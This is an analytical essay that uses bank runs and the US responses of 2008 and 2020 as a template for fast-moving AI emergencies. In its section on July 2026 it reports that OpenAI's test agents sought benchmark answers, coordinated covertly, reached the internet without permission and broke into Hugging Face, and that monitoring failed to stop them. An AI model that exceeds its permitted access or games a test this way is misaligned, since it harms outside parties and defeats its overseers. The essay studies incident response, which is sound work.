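# Financial crisis response as a template for fast-moving AI emergencies

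## How a financial panic works and what a rescuer can do about it

A financial panic is a rush by short-term lenders to pull their money out of many financial firms at once. Banking systems have suffered panics for hundreds of years. The damage spreads beyond finance because companies and households that had no part in the trouble lose access to credit. In 2008, 2020 and 2023, a small number of US officials had hours or days to stop a panic. They made emergency loans, guaranteed private firms' debts, and in 2008 also invested public money in banks.

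Advanced AI could confront governments with emergencies that move as fast as a financial panic. How to respond to such an emergency is still an open question, one of about 400 that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists for researchers to answer. Financial crises offer a partial precedent. Officials have had to act on poor information, largely through private firms, while the crisis got worse by the hour, and they have written at length about how they did it. But a method that works on panics may work only because of what a panic is, so this section starts with how a panic works.

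### Why a sound bank can fail

Banks use short-term borrowing, such as deposits, to fund long-term loans. Depositors want to be able to withdraw their savings on any day, while a family with a mortgage needs to know that the lender will not suddenly demand the money back. A bank can satisfy both because households do not all need their cash at the same time, according to the Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022). This arrangement also makes banks fragile.

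Diamond and Dybvig (1983) built the standard model of that fragility in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, and Diamond (2007) worked through it for a bank with 100 depositors in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*. In a version with simpler numbers, each of 100 people deposits $1, and the bank lends out the whole $100. The bank will collect $110 if it can wait for the loans to mature, but only $70 if it has to sell them today. Any depositor may take out $1 today, and those who wait share whatever the bank collects at maturity.

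Suppose that 10 depositors need cash today and everyone expects only those 10 to withdraw. The bank sells a seventh of its loans to raise the $10. The remaining loans bring in $94.29 at maturity, or about $1.05 for each of the other 90 depositors. That is more than the $1 each would get by withdrawing today, so they wait, as everyone expected.

Now suppose that each depositor expects all the others to withdraw. The bank can raise at most $70, so it pays the first 70 people in line and the last 30 get nothing. Someone who waits until maturity is certain to get nothing, while someone who joins the line has a 70% chance of getting a dollar. So everybody joins the line, and this expectation proves correct too, even though the loans are exactly as good as they were in the calm case. This is called a run, in which many creditors withdraw at once because each expects the others to.

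It does not take a belief in universal panic to start one. If *w* depositors withdraw today, each of those who wait will get

110 × (1 − *w*/70) ÷ (100 − *w*) dollars,

which is more than $1 only while *w* is below 17.5. With 17 withdrawals patience still pays, barely; with 18 it does not. The tipping point also moves with the market. If the loans would fetch $90 today instead of $70, it would take more than 45 withdrawals to make waiting a mistake, so every fall in the sale price leaves the bank easier to topple. Diamond's own example has no loss on early sale at all. His bank can sell its loans for the full $100, but it has promised $1.28 to anyone who leaves early, and the tipping point comes at about 56 withdrawals. The general condition is that a bank has promised more on demand than its assets would bring in today.

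Anything that changes many people's expectations at once can set off a run. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance, which can cause a run even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect others to act on it. He adds that a large lobby helps a bank, because passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run is under way.

Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* objects that real runs start with doubts about a bank's assets, which the model leaves out. In the United States between 1863 and 1913, runs typically came at the peak of the business cycle, when depositors could see loan defaults ahead. The objection is historically fair, but the model still explains why depositors' reaction to bad news can be so far out of proportion to it. How much of a run comes from fear and how much from bad loans matters a good deal to a rescuer,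 because a believable promise may cost nothing if fear is the whole problem, but somebody has to bear the loss if the loans really have gone bad.

Panics can also happen outside ordinary banks. Bernanke (2009), in *Reflections on a Year of Crisis*, written while he chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, observed that a panic is possible wherever short-term borrowing pays for assets that are slow to sell. By 2008, deposit insurance had made runs by ordinary savers rare (though large uninsured depositors would run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023), and that year's runs were mostly by professionals. Investment banks, for example, financed themselves with repos, which are very short loans against securities in which the lender advances somewhat less than the securities are worth. Each frightened lender acted sensibly in widening that margin, but borrowers then had to sell securities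 to make up the difference, which pushed prices down and frightened the lenders further.

Governments intervene in such episodes because of what happened in the 1930s. The number of US banks halved in three years, industrial production fell by 46% between January 1930 and March 1933, and unemployment rose to 25%. Bernanke's academic work, for which he shared the 2022 economics prize with Diamond and Dybvig, found that the bank failures explained most of the slump. Economists had tended to treat them as a result of it. The failures had this effect partly because each one destroyed years of knowledge about which borrowers were likely to repay.

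### Illiquid or insolvent

When the crowd arrives, the bank in the example is illiquid, meaning it cannot pay today although its assets exceed its debts. An insolvent bank owes more than its assets are worth, and time alone will not save it. Whether a bank is solvent therefore depends on the price used to value its assets. The bank in the example owes $100. It is solvent if its loans are valued at the $110 they will bring at maturity, but deeply insolvent if they are valued at the $70 they would bring today. The two valuations are close in calm markets but diverge in a panic, and nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to fear and how much to bad loans.

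Madigan (2009), who directed monetary affairs at the Federal Reserve, explains in *Bagehot's Dictum in Practice* why it is hard to tell an illiquid firm from an insolvent one. Forced sales eat into a firm's capital, so illiquidity can turn into insolvency. The price quotes that a central bank would use to check the firm's solvency may be erratic or missing. The central bank then has to use its judgment, both about the firm and about what its failure would do to everyone else, to decide whether to lend.

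Goodhart (1999), in *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort*, goes further and calls it a myth that central banks can generally tell illiquidity from insolvency. He argues that a modern bank short of cash borrows first from other banks and turns to the central bank only if they refuse, which they do because they doubt its solvency. So almost every applicant is suspected of being insolvent, and the central bank has no time to find out whether the suspicion is right. Few applicants are clearly solvent, but the Bank of New York was on 20 November 1985, when a computer fault left it paying for the government bonds it bought but unable to accept payment for those it sold. The shortfall was too large for any one private lender, and assembling a group would have taken too long, so the New York Fed lent the money overnight.

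A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to sound but illiquid firms when nobody else will. Central bankers still quote the rule from Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873): in a panic, lend early and without limit to solvent firms, against good collateral and at a high rate of interest. Some economists conclude that the idea of a solvent but illiquid bank is out of date, since an efficient market would always lend to a sound borrower. *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* (Rochet and Vives, 2004) offers a model in defence of the older view, which goes back to Bagehot.

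Goodhart points out that Bagehot's test concerned the collateral, not the borrower. The Bank of England had no good measure of an applicant's balance sheet, but it could judge the quality of the bills on offer, and the high rate would discourage those who did not need the money. The rule therefore lets a rescuer act without first determining whether the borrower is solvent, which nobody can do in time. Officials facing an AI emergency would want a similar test, crude enough to apply within the hour, but it is not obvious what that would be.

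### Three tools and who holds them

A rescuer in finance can lend, guarantee or inject capital. In the United States no single body can do all three.

Lending, the Federal Reserve's tool, deals with illiquidity. If a central bank lends to the bank in the example against the loans that will pay $110, the bank doesn't have to sell them for $70, and the central bank gets its money back when the loans mature. The Fed routinely lends to ordinary banks. To lend more widely, it relies on Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which requires its board to find "unusual and exigent circumstances." Madigan notes that the Fed used the clause in March 2008 for the first time in decades. By 2020 it also needed the Treasury secretary's approval, according to Brookings' *What did the Fed do in response to the COVID-19 crisis?* (2020).

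The Fed cannot lend without security. Bernanke says this is why it could not save the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 but could lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG a day after Lehman's bankruptcy. Lehman's collateral fell well short of what it needed, while AIG owned profitable insurance companies that could secure a loan, as he explained at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ten Years On*. Banks are also reluctant to borrow from the central bank because it makes them look weak, a problem Madigan thinks Bagehot did not anticipate. In March 2020 eight big banks agreed to borrow at the same time to remove the stigma.

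A guarantee is a promise to pay if the bank cannot. If depositors believe it, they have no reason to run. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees bank deposits up to a limit, which Congress raised to $250,000 in October 2008. A legal provision called the systemic risk exception allows it to protect more than insured deposits, as it did for Wachovia on 29 September 2008, according to the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*. The Treasury also guaranteed money market funds that month, which invest in short-term debt and which many savers treat like bank accounts. Diamond and Dybvig argue that governments are the natural source of such guarantees because they can raise the money through taxes, while a private insurer has to hold enough reserves to cover its promise.

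An insolvent bank needs capital, which is money that it does not have to repay on demand, and a government can supply it by buying shares in the bank. Suppose that the loans in the example will pay only $90 at maturity. Lending to the bank would only postpone its failure, and a guarantee would cost at least $10, but buying $20 of shares would bring the bank's assets back to $110. The Treasury can buy the shares, but Congress must approve the money. In *Firefighting*, Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2019) recall that their powers at the Fed, the New York Fed and the Treasury were not enough to stop the panic until Congress passed the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in October 2008. Even then they could not force banks to take capital, so they had to make the terms attractive enough for healthy banks to accept it alongside weak ones. The programme eventually put money into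 more than 700 banks.

The tools work best together. On 14 October 2008, US authorities jointly announced Treasury capital for banks, FDIC guarantees of new bank debt and continued Fed lending. In 2020, the Treasury used money from its Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve it can use without a new vote in Congress, to cover any losses on several Fed lending programmes.

### The crises of 2007–09 and March 2020

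The 2008 crisis grew out of losses on US mortgages and took more than a year to reach its worst point. The 2020 crisis came with the pandemic, when investors sold even safe assets in what Brookings calls a "dash for cash". Some of the Fed's 2020 programmes were new, but the earliest ones copied designs from 2008 (New York Fed, *Federal Reserve 13(3) Facilities Announced during COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2020).

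| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August 2007 | The French bank BNP Paribas freezes three funds because it cannot value their mortgage assets |
| 12 December 2007 | The Fed announces loan auctions for banks, and dollar lines for the European and Swiss central banks |
| 14–16 March 2008 | The Fed lends to the investment bank Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy it, and the Fed opens lending to other securities dealers |
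| 7 September 2008 | The government takes control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| 15 September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
| 16 September 2008 | The Fed lends $85 billion to AIG; shares in a large money market fund fall below $1 |
| 19 September 2008 | The Treasury guarantees money market funds |
| 29 September 2008 | The House of Representatives votes down the rescue bill |
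| 3 October 2008 | Congress passes a revised bill, creating TARP |
| 10 October 2008 | Finance ministers and central bankers of the G7 countries pledge to prevent further failures of major institutions |
| 14 October 2008 | The US announces its package of capital, guarantees and lending; nine large banks accept capital |
| 10 February 2009 | The Treasury and bank regulators outline a new strategy, including stress tests of 19 large banking groups |
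| 3 March 2020 | The Fed makes its first emergency interest rate cut of the pandemic |
| 15 March 2020 | The Fed cuts rates to near zero and promises to buy at least $700 billion of bonds |
| 17–18 March 2020 | The Fed revives three lending programmes from 2008 |
| 23 March 2020 | The Fed makes its bond purchases open-ended and announces support for corporate borrowing |

### What counts as an AI emergency

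An AI emergency is an event that AI causes or drives and that threatens serious harm within hours or days. We distinguish four types because a rescuer would need to respond to each differently.

- An AI-driven cyberattack on essential services, such as hospitals, electricity or payments.
- AI agents acting outside their operators' control. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and using other computers, and the harm need not be anyone's intention.
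- Stolen or published weights with dangerous abilities. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has a copy can run it.
- The sudden loss of an AI service that many people and firms depend on. The cause might be a technical failure, or a shutdown order, meaning a government instruction to slow, suspend or stop an AI system.

Barnett and Scher cover much of the same ground from the perspective of catastrophic risk. Their four dangers include loss of control and misuse, and they treat the security of weights as a separate research problem. They do not include the loss of a service, perhaps because it seems mild compared with human extinction. Yet this type of emergency looks the most like a bank run. Customers who expect a shortage may all rush to the same rival provider and overload it, and a believable promise of spare capacity could in principle persuade them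 to stay with their current one.

The other three lack that feature. A run stops once enough people believe it will stop, but a cyberattack does not weaken because the public has regained confidence, and a copied set of weights works just as well whatever a government announces. These emergencies could still cause panic, for instance if depositors ran on a bank whose systems an attacker had disabled. The Fed and the FDIC could then respond to the run with their existing tools while others dealt with the attack.

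## The delay between first warnings and decisive action

A rescuer's tools don't help until somebody decides that there is an emergency, which took a long time in the 2008 crisis. Fourteen months passed between 9 August 2007, when BNP Paribas froze three of its funds, and 14 October 2008, when the US government announced that it would put capital into banks. In March 2020, the Fed went from its first emergency rate cut to open-ended bond purchases in 20 days.

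The evidence on those 14 months is unusually good because the Federal Open Market Committee, the group of Fed officials that sets interest rates, publishes word-for-word transcripts of its meetings about five years later. The 2008 transcripts run to 1,865 pages, according to Carrier Management (2014). Readers can see what officials believed when they made each decision, which often differs from what people remember believing.

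### From a market problem to a crisis

The committee met on 7 August 2007, two days before the freeze. According to a news report that Artepolitica reposted, its members doubted that foreclosures could cause a financial crisis and saw too little evidence that the trouble was slowing the economy. On 10 August, Bernanke convened them by telephone at 8:45 a.m.

The transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007* shows that policymakers already knew a good deal by then. William Dudley, who ran the Fed's market operations, told the committee that the European Central Bank had supplied banks with €94.8 billion the day before and €61 billion that morning. The Fed had added $24 billion and then $19 billion. Buyers of commercial paper, which is short-term company debt, would lend only overnight or for a week, so more debt came due every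 day. The latest filings from two big mortgage lenders, Washington Mutual and Countrywide, had unnerved investors.

Bernanke said trading in securities built on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) had stopped because nobody knew what they were worth. He argued that Fed lending would give the market time to find new prices, and called this "a question of market functioning, not a question of bailing anybody out." Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed joked that nothing was wrong with the markets, except that in some of them the amounts traded "just happen to be zero right now." Timothy Geithner, who headed the New York Fed, saw no funding pressure at the large diversified firms, some of which reported that money was flowing in, though he warned that this could change quickly.

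A week later the Federal Reserve (2007) cut the rate on its direct loans to banks by half a point and offered them for up to 30 days. Its *FOMC statement* (2007) of the same day said that the risks to growth had "increased appreciably", but the committee left its main interest rate alone. These decisions fitted the diagnosis that sound firms were short of cash. If that was right, the Fed should lend to them, and nobody needed to ask Congress for capital.

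The diagnosis changed slowly. On 9 January 2008 Dudley reported that markets were working somewhat better than in December. In March the Fed had to rescue Bear Stearns. In June, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of June 24-25, 2008*, the committee heard that Lehman Brothers was under the most stress but that its lenders were being "patient". This offered limited reassurance, because lenders lose patience all at once in a run. The Fed was still watching Lehman when it failed in September, and staff briefing papers dated 11 September charted the firm's share price up to that day.

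### The meeting of 16 September 2008

Lehman filed for bankruptcy the day before a scheduled meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released* reproduces the opening lines, in which Bernanke apologised for starting late and explained that Geithner was away because of worries about AIG. An official then told the committee that investors had withdrawn large sums from the Reserve Fund, a money market fund that would set off a wider run that week. Crane Data quotes the official as adding, "I am actually not sure how that was resolved."

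The committee held its main rate at 2%. Fed staff saw no significant change in the economic outlook, according to Treasury & Risk's *How quantitative easing came to be* (2014). The economy then shrank at an annual rate of 8.3%. Carrier Management reports that members worried Lehman's failure would do great damage but feared a rate cut would be an over-reaction, and that Bernanke told them he was torn. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed favoured a quarter-point cut. The committee had cut the rate to 1% by the end of October and cut it to 0.25% in December, BuzzFeed recounts.

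Slate's *New Documents Show How the Fed Blew It* (2014) makes the harshest case against the committee, arguing that its members knew the data pointed towards a rate cut, never seriously debated one, and chose to do nothing. The last charge is unfair. At the same meeting Bernanke asked for authority to lend unlimited dollars to foreign central banks, so that he would have his "own bazooka", as quoted in City A.M.'s *The Federal Reserve has finally released minutes from its 2008 meeting*. The Fed also lent AIG $85 billion that day. It acted forcefully against a shortage of cash but had not grasped how much the shortage would harm the rest of the economy. Six weeks later Geithner told the committee that he expected a recession at least as bad as that of 1990–91, and possibly worse than those of the 1980s, according to the Federal Reserve transcript of 28–29 October.

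### Why it took 14 months

Officials may be slow to act because they do not see the trouble, because they mistake it for something milder, or because they understand it but lack the legal power or political consent to act. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better monitoring will not help officials who have the facts but misread them, and neither monitoring nor good judgment will help those who lack the power or consent to act.

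Before August 2007 the Fed paid little attention to risks to the financial system as a whole. According to an analysis on VoxEU, very few of the 1,000 to 1,500 documents it published each year dealt with them. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had frightened regulators into arranging a rescue, came up in 12 of 14,253 documents over the following decade. The Fed still had gaps in its knowledge on 10 August 2007, when Geithner told a colleague who asked whether any European or Japanese institution was in serious trouble that the Fed had no direct information. But from then on the committee received steady bad news, so a lack of information explains little of the delay.

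Misreading the evidence explains more of the delay. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) studied the committee's transcripts to learn why it was so slow to recognise the coming collapse. They drew on theories of culture and framing, which concern how a shared way of thinking makes some facts look connected and others irrelevant. Members knew about housing, subprime loans and the securities made from those loans, but did not connect them. In the abstract of a talk on the research, Fligstein says this was because the Fed made sense of the economy through macroeconomic theory, which made the connections hard to see. An earlier version of the paper found little recognition of a serious financial crisis as late as December 2007, according to Economic Sociology's *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014).

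The call of 10 August 2007 fits this account only in part. Bernanke traced the frozen markets to subprime securities that day, and Geithner supposed that European banks held a lot of them. They missed the connection from the frozen markets to the largest US firms, and from there to jobs and output. The staff forecast of 16 September 2008, which barely moved after Lehman's bankruptcy, is better evidence for the sociologists' view. But some of what looks like a habit of mind in these transcripts may just reflect the committee's agenda. Its job is to set interest rates, so its members would have talked mostly about growth and inflation whatever theory they held.

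Lack of authority mattered most at the end. At a meeting on 16 September, Bernanke told his colleagues that the government should ideally decide before a crisis when and on what terms it will help an important firm. The United States had no such arrangement. Rosengren called the decision to let Lehman fail a "calculated bet" (both remarks appear in American Banker's *Fed officials found crisis tools lacking 2008 record shows*). Bernanke also asked at the meeting when the time would come for the government to spend money. Congress did not approve the spending until 3 October, after the House had first rejected it, and the Treasury announced its investment in banks 11 days later.

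Getting consent therefore visibly took only about four weeks of the 14 months. That figure understates the problem, because misreading a crisis and lacking consent to act reinforce each other. Officials who thought they faced a problem of market functioning had no reason to ask Congress for $700 billion, and Congress would probably have refused them in 2007 anyway. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had recorded its weaknesses well before the run of 2023, which suggests that officials were still slow to act on trouble they had noticed.

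### Hindsight and false alarms

Officials in 2007 could not tell which warnings mattered, though anyone who reads the transcripts today can pick them out with hindsight. Geithner's report that money was flowing into the big firms was presumably accurate on the morning he gave it. Even in September 2008, the latest inflation figures officials had were for July, and inflation had been rising.

Acting early also has drawbacks when the danger turns out to be small. On the August call, Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed asked what the Fed was getting in return for helping creditors whose behaviour he called reckless. He was worried about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when they expect to be rescued. A needless rate cut could also add to inflation. In finance, even a warning can do harm, because an official who announces that a bank may be in danger can cause the run he fears.

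Acting early is worthwhile if the probability that a loss will otherwise happen is greater than the cost of preventing it divided by the size of the loss. A precaution that costs $1 billion and prevents a loss of $100 billion makes sense at any probability above 1%. Critics with hindsight in effect treat the probability as 100%, which is unfair to an official who had good grounds for thinking it was 0.5%.

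But this defends only officials who weighed the odds. A weaker version of Slate's complaint is still valid, since the committee may have been right to keep rates unchanged given what it knew, but wrong to spend so little time on the question. Also, not every early step had a high *C*. The Fed and the Treasury could have drafted a rescue law in private in the spring of 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, with almost no downside and without frightening anyone.

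### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for its answers. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to figures from the evaluation group METR and its partner Redwood Research cited in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

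Accounts of the incident give conflicting dates. Those below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to an internal software service, the first known case | |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file | |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices an agent doing so and using the message board | The leaders who handle the July incident are unaware of the board |
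| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious activity on the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use knocks out the software service, and a second alert follows | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
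| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | On 17 July OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert arrives at 12:03 | Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
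| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face's own timeline starts earlier, at 02:28 on 9 July, and ends at 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The start dates probably differ because Hugging Face counts from the agents' first action, while OpenAI counts from 11 July, when the agents first obtained secret information from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) also caused confusion by writing in its 21 July announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert on 19 July, but that alert was for activity on OpenAI's own network, and it came six days after Hugging Face had ended the break-in.

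OpenAI went eight days from the start of the break-in without a relevant alert, and nine without knowing that its agents were involved. The attack was public knowledge for four of those days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous AI agents and said the company did not know which model powered them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police. Hugging Face found out whose model it was on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders discovered Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

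Hugging Face had found the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring. Its analysts then tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The analysts switched to a model they ran themselves and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

#### What held OpenAI back

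Part of the delay arose because OpenAI did not run its automated monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Yet people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the company treated them as something more ordinary. Suspicious network activity during a hacking test is easy to mistake for part of the test. When OpenAI found a compromised server, it rebuilt it, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Like the Fed in August 2007, OpenAI applied a sensible remedy to the problem it thought it had, but it had far less time to correct the mistake. The Fed had more than a year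 of further meetings. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrative control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

This reading involves some guesswork about why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The Fed's transcripts, by contrast, show why officials held rates on 16 September 2008.

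OpenAI owned the tests and had the legal authority to stop them without asking anyone. It began to do so five and a half hours after the third alert, and in the meantime the agents gained control of more of its research network. Consent within the company may have been harder to get. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report on an earlier warning. According to the report, two employees told top executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during testing, and the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the old ones were unclear.

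Hugging Face could cut off access to its own network, but it could not stop the agents at their source. Unlike the Fed, which always knew which firms it was dealing with, Hugging Face did not even know whom to call.

#### The case for pausing early

OpenAI also appeals to hindsight in its two publications of 26 August. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have". The stronger wording seems right. Pausing one test on 27 June would have delayed some research but, unlike action against a bank, would not have caused depositors to panic. The incident led OpenAI to shut down a family of research models and put its largest planned training run on hold. *C* was therefore small compared with *L*, so even a modest suspicion justified a pause. The argument would weaken if such tests often set off harmless alerts,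 because staff would then incur *C* repeatedly.

OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity when the most severe kind of alert arrives, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test went on because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Like Bagehot's rule of looking at the collateral instead of the borrower, the new rule lets people act before they know what is wrong. But a person or an automated monitor still has to grade the alert as severe, and on 27 June the people on call thought they were looking at a test.

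## Tools authorised in advance and tools improvised during the crisis

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after the break-in, so that the next people on call won't have to argue about whether they may stop a test. US officials had few such rules in 2008. By April they had a fair idea of what they might have to do for the banks, but they lacked the legal power to do it. That autumn they stretched an old law and hurried a new one through Congress. In March 2020 the Fed could bring back programmes it had designed 12 years earlier, which saved weeks of deciding what to do but little of the time needed to get a programme running.

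### A plan without legal authority

After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the Treasury began to plan for something worse. Swagel (2009), then the department's assistant secretary for economic policy, describes the work in *The Financial Crisis*. He and Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do if the banks ran short of capital, and called it "Break the Glass", after fire alarms kept behind glass for emergencies. In April, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took both men to Bernanke's office to go through the plan, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

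The memo gave the Treasury four options: buy the banks' bad assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans so that fewer borrowers would default. Forecasters expected US financial firms to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a fund of $500 billion.

All four options needed a vote in Congress, and the two men saw no chance of getting one. The economy was still growing, and the tax rebates Congress had passed in February were only beginning to reach households. Swagel also could not imagine Congress creating so large a fund and the Treasury then leaving it unused. Congress would agree only if Paulson and Bernanke declared that the financial system was about to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

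Officials used the quiet months after Bear Stearns to prepare in private, but they wrote a memo listing options rather than a bill. When Treasury and Fed staff looked for ways to steady the whole system in the week Lehman failed, they returned to much the same options. The earlier work saved them some thinking, but Congress still took 13 days to pass a law after receiving a proposal, and officials still had to rush to write the terms on which the government would buy bank shares over four days in October.

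### The stretched loan to AIG

Until Congress acted, the Fed had to use its power to lend under Section 13(3) for problems that called for capital. It had already stretched that power to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns. It lent without recourse, so it could not pursue the borrower if the collateral fell short, and in effect it bore the losses on $29 billion of doubtful assets. Swagel regards such a loan as economically close to buying the assets outright, but harder for outsiders to see. He recalls that Washington took some time to notice, and that the Treasury kept this in mind when it designed later rescues.

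The Fed stretched the clause again on 16 September 2008, when it lent AIG $85 billion. The Fed itself judged whether a borrower's collateral was good enough. Swagel concedes that the Fed could in principle have lent against whatever assets Lehman had not yet pledged, which was "essentially what it did with AIG", though he thinks this would only have given Lehman time to fail in a more orderly way. Officials feared that AIG's bankruptcy would spread much further than Lehman's, and no other agency had money to offer.

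The terms of the loan were also legally doubtful, because the Fed required AIG to give the government a stake of nearly 80%. A large shareholder, Starr International, sued. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that Section 13(3) did not allow the Fed to demand the stake, but he awarded no damages. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2017 because Starr had no standing to bring the claim, which left unsettled whether the Fed had the power to demand the stake.

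The loan also did not fix AIG's shortage of capital. The government later replaced Fed lending with TARP money, partly to head off a downgrade that would have forced AIG to post more collateral. Swagel later argued, in an abstract that appears in beSpacific's *Legal, Political and Institutional Constraints on the Financial Crisis Policy Response*, that the Fed's discretion had reached its limits by September 2008.

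### TARP's change of purpose

Paulson had come to the same conclusion, and on 17 September he told his staff that any large rescue must have the explicit approval of Congress. He would not ask the Fed to take it on, nor would he look for a loophole, such as reinterpreting a July housing law to gain access to an unused $300 billion. Three days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to buy $700 billion of mortgage-related assets, with a clause that barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congress rejected that clause and added many layers of oversight to what became TARP.

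On 14 October, 11 days after the law passed, the Treasury changed the plan and said it would put $250 billion into bank shares. Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), a note the law firm wrote to clients the next day, attributed the move to the "extraordinary discretion" that Congress had just granted.

The bank from the earlier example shows why a given sum helps a bank more when the Treasury spends it on shares than on assets. The bank's loans would fetch $70 in a panic. Suppose the Treasury has $20 to spend, and news of its buying raises the value of the loans to $80. The $20 then buys a quarter of them, which were worth $17.50 before, so the bank gains $2.50 on the loans it sells and $7.50 on those it keeps. If prices fall back, it loses the $7.50 again. Had the Treasury spent the $20 on shares, the bank would have gained $20 whatever happened to prices.

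Many economists made this argument in September. Swagel answers that House Republicans would have cast no votes for a bill that looked like nationalising the banks, and Democrats would not have passed something so unpopular on their own. He insists that Paulson really intended to buy assets. Paulson disliked government ownership of banks, and with about $2 trillion of mortgages and related securities on US firms' books, $700 billion looked like enough. Markets then got worse, and the extra interest that banks charged one another for one-month loans, a common measure of distrust, rose from about 2.5 percentage points when the law passed to nearly 3.5 the following week.

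Treasury staff had been working on a scheme to match private investment in banks, but by October there were hardly any private investors to match. Between 9 and 13 October, they worked with bank regulators and outside lawyers to design a different investment almost from scratch.

They could do this only because the law was loosely worded. Even the three-page draft would have covered shares in companies that make mortgage loans. The law's more specific provisions caused trouble. Congress required the Treasury to take warrants (rights to buy shares later) in any firm that sold it assets, which muddled the prices in the auctions staff were planning. Congress also barred the Treasury from paying more for a security than the seller had paid, which discouraged investors from taking bad assets off the banks in the meantime.

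The Treasury lost trust by using so much discretion. Swagel admits that the Treasury explained the change badly and that hostility grew in Congress. Six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), one of the bodies Congress had set up to oversee the programme, was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

### What the Fed reused in March 2020

Kashkari was also involved in the response to the next crisis, as president of the Minneapolis Fed and a member of the committee that met by video call on Sunday 15 March 2020. It was one of five emergency policy meetings that month, according to Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026). In the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, he told colleagues that the Treasury and the Fed were always too slow and too timid in 2008 because they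 never knew whether they had seen the worst. He argued that this time they should risk doing too much.

Some tools were ready that day. The Fed already bought bonds routinely, so its trading desk could plan to buy $40 billion of Treasury bonds on the Monday, within a day of the announcement. The Fed could also cut the rate on its ordinary loans to banks and lengthen them to 90 days.

The Fed's old emergency programmes were not ready to use. Lorie Logan, who ran its market operations, reported that on Friday 13 March companies had almost stopped issuing commercial paper with maturities longer than a week. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed had heard from large, well-established companies all weekend. When members asked about the 2008 programme for buying such paper, the chair, Jerome Powell, replied that trying to "slam them together for today didn't work." Andreas Lehnert, the Fed's director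 of financial stability, had explained that part of the difficulty was that the 2008 programme bought only the safest paper. The riskier part of the market had grown a lot since then and was now under the most pressure, so the Fed had to decide which companies to help.

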